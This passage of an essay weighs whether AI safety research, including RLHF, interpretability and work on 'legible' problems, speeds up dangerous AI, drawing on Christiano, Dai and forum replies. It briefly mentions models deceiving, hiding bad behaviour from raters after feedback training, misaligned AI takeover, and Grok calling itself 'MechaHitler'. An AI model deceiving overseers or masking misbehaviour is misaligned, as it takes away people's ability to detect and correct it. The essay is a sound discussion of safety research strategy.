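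The disagreement exposes a weakness in the two-step test. Ordinary ability tests measure how well a model usually answers, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot also cares how often it does something terrible. A safety method that made such failures rarer could bring billions of dollars into AI without changing any ability score.

Another critic, in the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed human feedback anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or better can matter even if others would have done it eventually, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right, but the more he relies on the claim that others would have done the work anyway, the less benefit he can claim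 for it, even though the harm is also smaller.

By 2026 the speed-up itself was less in dispute, and even Sam Marks accepted it when he defended such research against Ngo's criticism.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. Christiano's method changed what models did, whereas interpretability findings can help AI developers just by giving them ideas.

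One case began with work at Anthropic on "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word in a text and predict that the next word will be the one that followed it before. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces the influence of this finding on H3, a language model design that other researchers published in December 2022. Most language models are transformers, which compare every word in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for that step. With H3, the computation only slightly more than doubles. Its designers said the induction-head research inspired their account of how a small model can look up something it read earlier. The designers of Hyena,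 a later design based on H3, wrote that it "would not have been possible" without research on the inner workings of transformers, among other things.

This shows that *b* can be positive for interpretability, but not that it was large. The case study predicted that neither design would bring general AI much closer. In the discussion below it, another researcher said other papers had credited interpretability for improvements, but as far as he knew, none of those improvements had reached the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as the networks get bigger.

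A critic replied that interpretability had done just as little for alignment. He could think of only one new alignment method from it, and he had seen more papers that used it for capabilities. More people work on capabilities and the problems are easier, so he expected capabilities researchers to make better use of any general discovery. He wanted researchers to study how models represent values, because discoveries about that would be much less useful to someone who only wanted a more capable model.

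Another commenter questioned whether an easier problem gains more from a discovery. If engineers already have many ways to make models more capable, one more may hardly help them, whereas a single workable alignment method could make a very large difference if nobody has a good one. The objection is fair because *b* has to count only the improvement over what engineers would have done otherwise, but it doesn't show that interpretability will provide such a method.

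*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, describes a larger effect on capabilities. It credits long study of attention, the mechanism by which transformers compare words, with "numerous fundamental improvements". For example, researchers investigated why models attend heavily to some positions in a text regardless of their meaning. The essay counts informal analysis as interpretability, which partly explains why it finds more successes than the commenters did. It also treats the improvements as a point in the field's favour and recommends looking for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. People who take up interpretability for that reason will be trying to advance capabilities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to avoid.

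More recent work has been closer to what the critic wanted. In 2026, for example, Vetter and colleagues corrected misaligned models by adjusting their internal features. Li and colleagues had a less encouraging result, which suggests that such a correction may not carry over from one model to another.

### Whether to publish it

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* considers whether to publish, a decision MIRI had faced over its own theory. Publication lets more people check and extend the work, attracts newcomers and helps researchers' careers. But most people who read a machine learning paper care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can take back an idea once it is online.

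The post suggests choosing the audience for a result according to its risk. Researchers could send a dangerous result to a few trusted people, put a less dangerous one on a forum where many readers care about alignment, and submit a safe one to a large conference. A small finding about one part of a network is probably safe to publish anywhere, while a basic discovery about how networks store information may not be.

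Most of the effect on capabilities probably comes from a few discoveries, so a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that a paper explaining something fundamental will also be harmless. The post also argues that interpretability may have done little for capabilities so far only because it hasn't worked very well, and that better tools would help both safety and capabilities. One contributor thought that to detect deception reliably, people might have to understand a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that level of understanding to carry a high risk of very large capability gains, and he wanted researchers to set up ways of sharing secrets before they needed them.

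Others thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whom to share it with. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, said it was often better not to do work that was too dangerous to publish. He added that methods that make a model easier to understand often make it perform worse, so developers would have little reason to copy them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also preferred to avoid projects that would do harm if published, but he strongly opposed secrecy as a general policy. He wanted a large, open field that valued understanding models over improving them, and thought newcomers worried far too much about side effects.

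Nanda's position is stronger for small results than for the discoveries the field hopes to make. If understanding remains poor, publishing results does little harm but also little good. If the field succeeds, *a* and *b* may both become large at about the same time, and researchers will have to decide quickly whether to trust outsiders with the results.

### Problems that developers can see

Safety research can bring dangerous AI closer even if nobody uses it to make a model more capable, as Dai explained in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and governments can understand it well enough that they probably won't allow an AI to be deployed until it is solved. He calls a problem "illegible" if they don't notice or understand it, so they may deploy the AI without a solution.

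Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, and so leaves less time to work on illegible ones. Dai therefore thought that work on very legible problems might have little value, or even do harm. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

An example, which is not Dai's, shows when this happens. Suppose the engineering of a powerful AI takes 5 years, the legible safety problems take 10 and the illegible ones take 15. Leaders deploy the AI once the engineering is done and the legible problems are solved, which is in year 10, five years before the illegible problems are solved. Now suppose extra researchers solve the legible problems in 6 years.

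| What happens | When leaders deploy the AI | How long the illegible problems stay unsolved after that |
|---|---|---|
| No extra work | Year 10 | 5 years |
| Researchers solve the legible problems sooner | Year 6 | 9 years |
| Somebody makes the illegible problems legible | Year 15 | No time |

If the engineering took 12 years, the extra work would not change the deployment date, because leaders would still be waiting for the engineering. Dai's argument therefore applies only when a safety problem is delaying deployment.

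He said the idea came to him when he tried to understand why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic, even though he had wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. His examples of legible problems were a chatbot that says it wants to exterminate humanity or helps terrorists make biological weapons. He left illegible examples out of the post because readers would probably not recognise them as real problems and would argue about them instead. A few days later he listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including the need for AIs to be competent at philosophy and the danger that AIs which coordinate much better than humans will concentrate wealth and power.

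The two-step test can't detect this effect, since the researcher may have made the model safer without making it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a similar objection, that safety work might give people a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. They answered that many companies had no credible safety effort yet, but that researchers should watch for the danger. Dai's argument is harder to answer this way because it doesn't depend on a false sense of security about the problem researchers worked on, which they may have solved completely.

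### Replies to Dai

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competition would make companies deploy an AI even if somebody clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

In the example, leaders who never waited for safety would deploy the AI in year 5 whatever researchers did. Solving the legible problems in year 6 instead of year 10 would only help, because those problems would do harm for one year instead of five. Making other problems legible would not delay deployment. Dai answered that his argument still applied to whichever problems do delay deployment. This preserves the argument but makes it harder to use, because researchers have to predict which problems those are. One reader said the post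 had made him care slightly less about preventing AI from helping with weapons of mass destruction. If companies would release a model that could give such help anyway, he would be giving up useful protection without delaying the release.

Another reader distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai said the case against capability research has the same form, because a more capable AI is dangerous only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reader thought capability research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. This difference is real for a new model but less clear for a theoretical result, such as the decision theory results Dai had worried about.

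The same reader was more concerned that solving legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and his main example was human feedback. Training a model on ratings removes behaviour that looks bad to the raters, so any bad behaviour that remains may be harder to see. Christiano had answered this concern in 2023. He said that researchers can still train models without human feedback or with deliberately weak supervision, and that human feedback makes it easier to produce realistic failures to study. He also expected that, without human feedback, developers would hide superficial problems by cruder methods.

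Dai thought Christiano's general defence would be that some legible problems have to be solved first. Researchers might need to align present models before they could learn to align much more capable ones, which is a less legible problem. Dai accepted this was possible, but wanted Christiano to consider whether other problems were even less legible and safer to work on.

Another objection was that many researchers already think this way. They try to choose problems that AI companies are neglecting, since companies will solve the obvious ones themselves. One reader found the same logic in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. On this view, people mostly disagree about which problems leaders will still be missing when they deploy a very powerful AI. Researchers who study trained models tend to think that many technical problems are still hard for executives to recognize, and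 that the others will become obvious as AI improves. Dai expects important philosophical problems to stay hidden.

Another reply was that an AI could cause a catastrophe before deployment, while its developers were still training or testing it. Delaying deployment would not prevent such a catastrophe, so safety work that made training less dangerous could be valuable even if the problem it addressed was legible.

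Dai also used the argument to criticise MIRI's campaign to stop AI development. He thought the institute focused too much on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. If somebody found a convincing way to align AI, politicians would see no reason to keep waiting, although other serious problems would remain. But a campaign about many obscure problems may persuade nobody, and Dai found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining his whole list to the people who needed to understand it. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, he hoped that future AI advisers might understand the problems instead. Many of the problems are philosophical, however, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he counted this need among the illegible problems.
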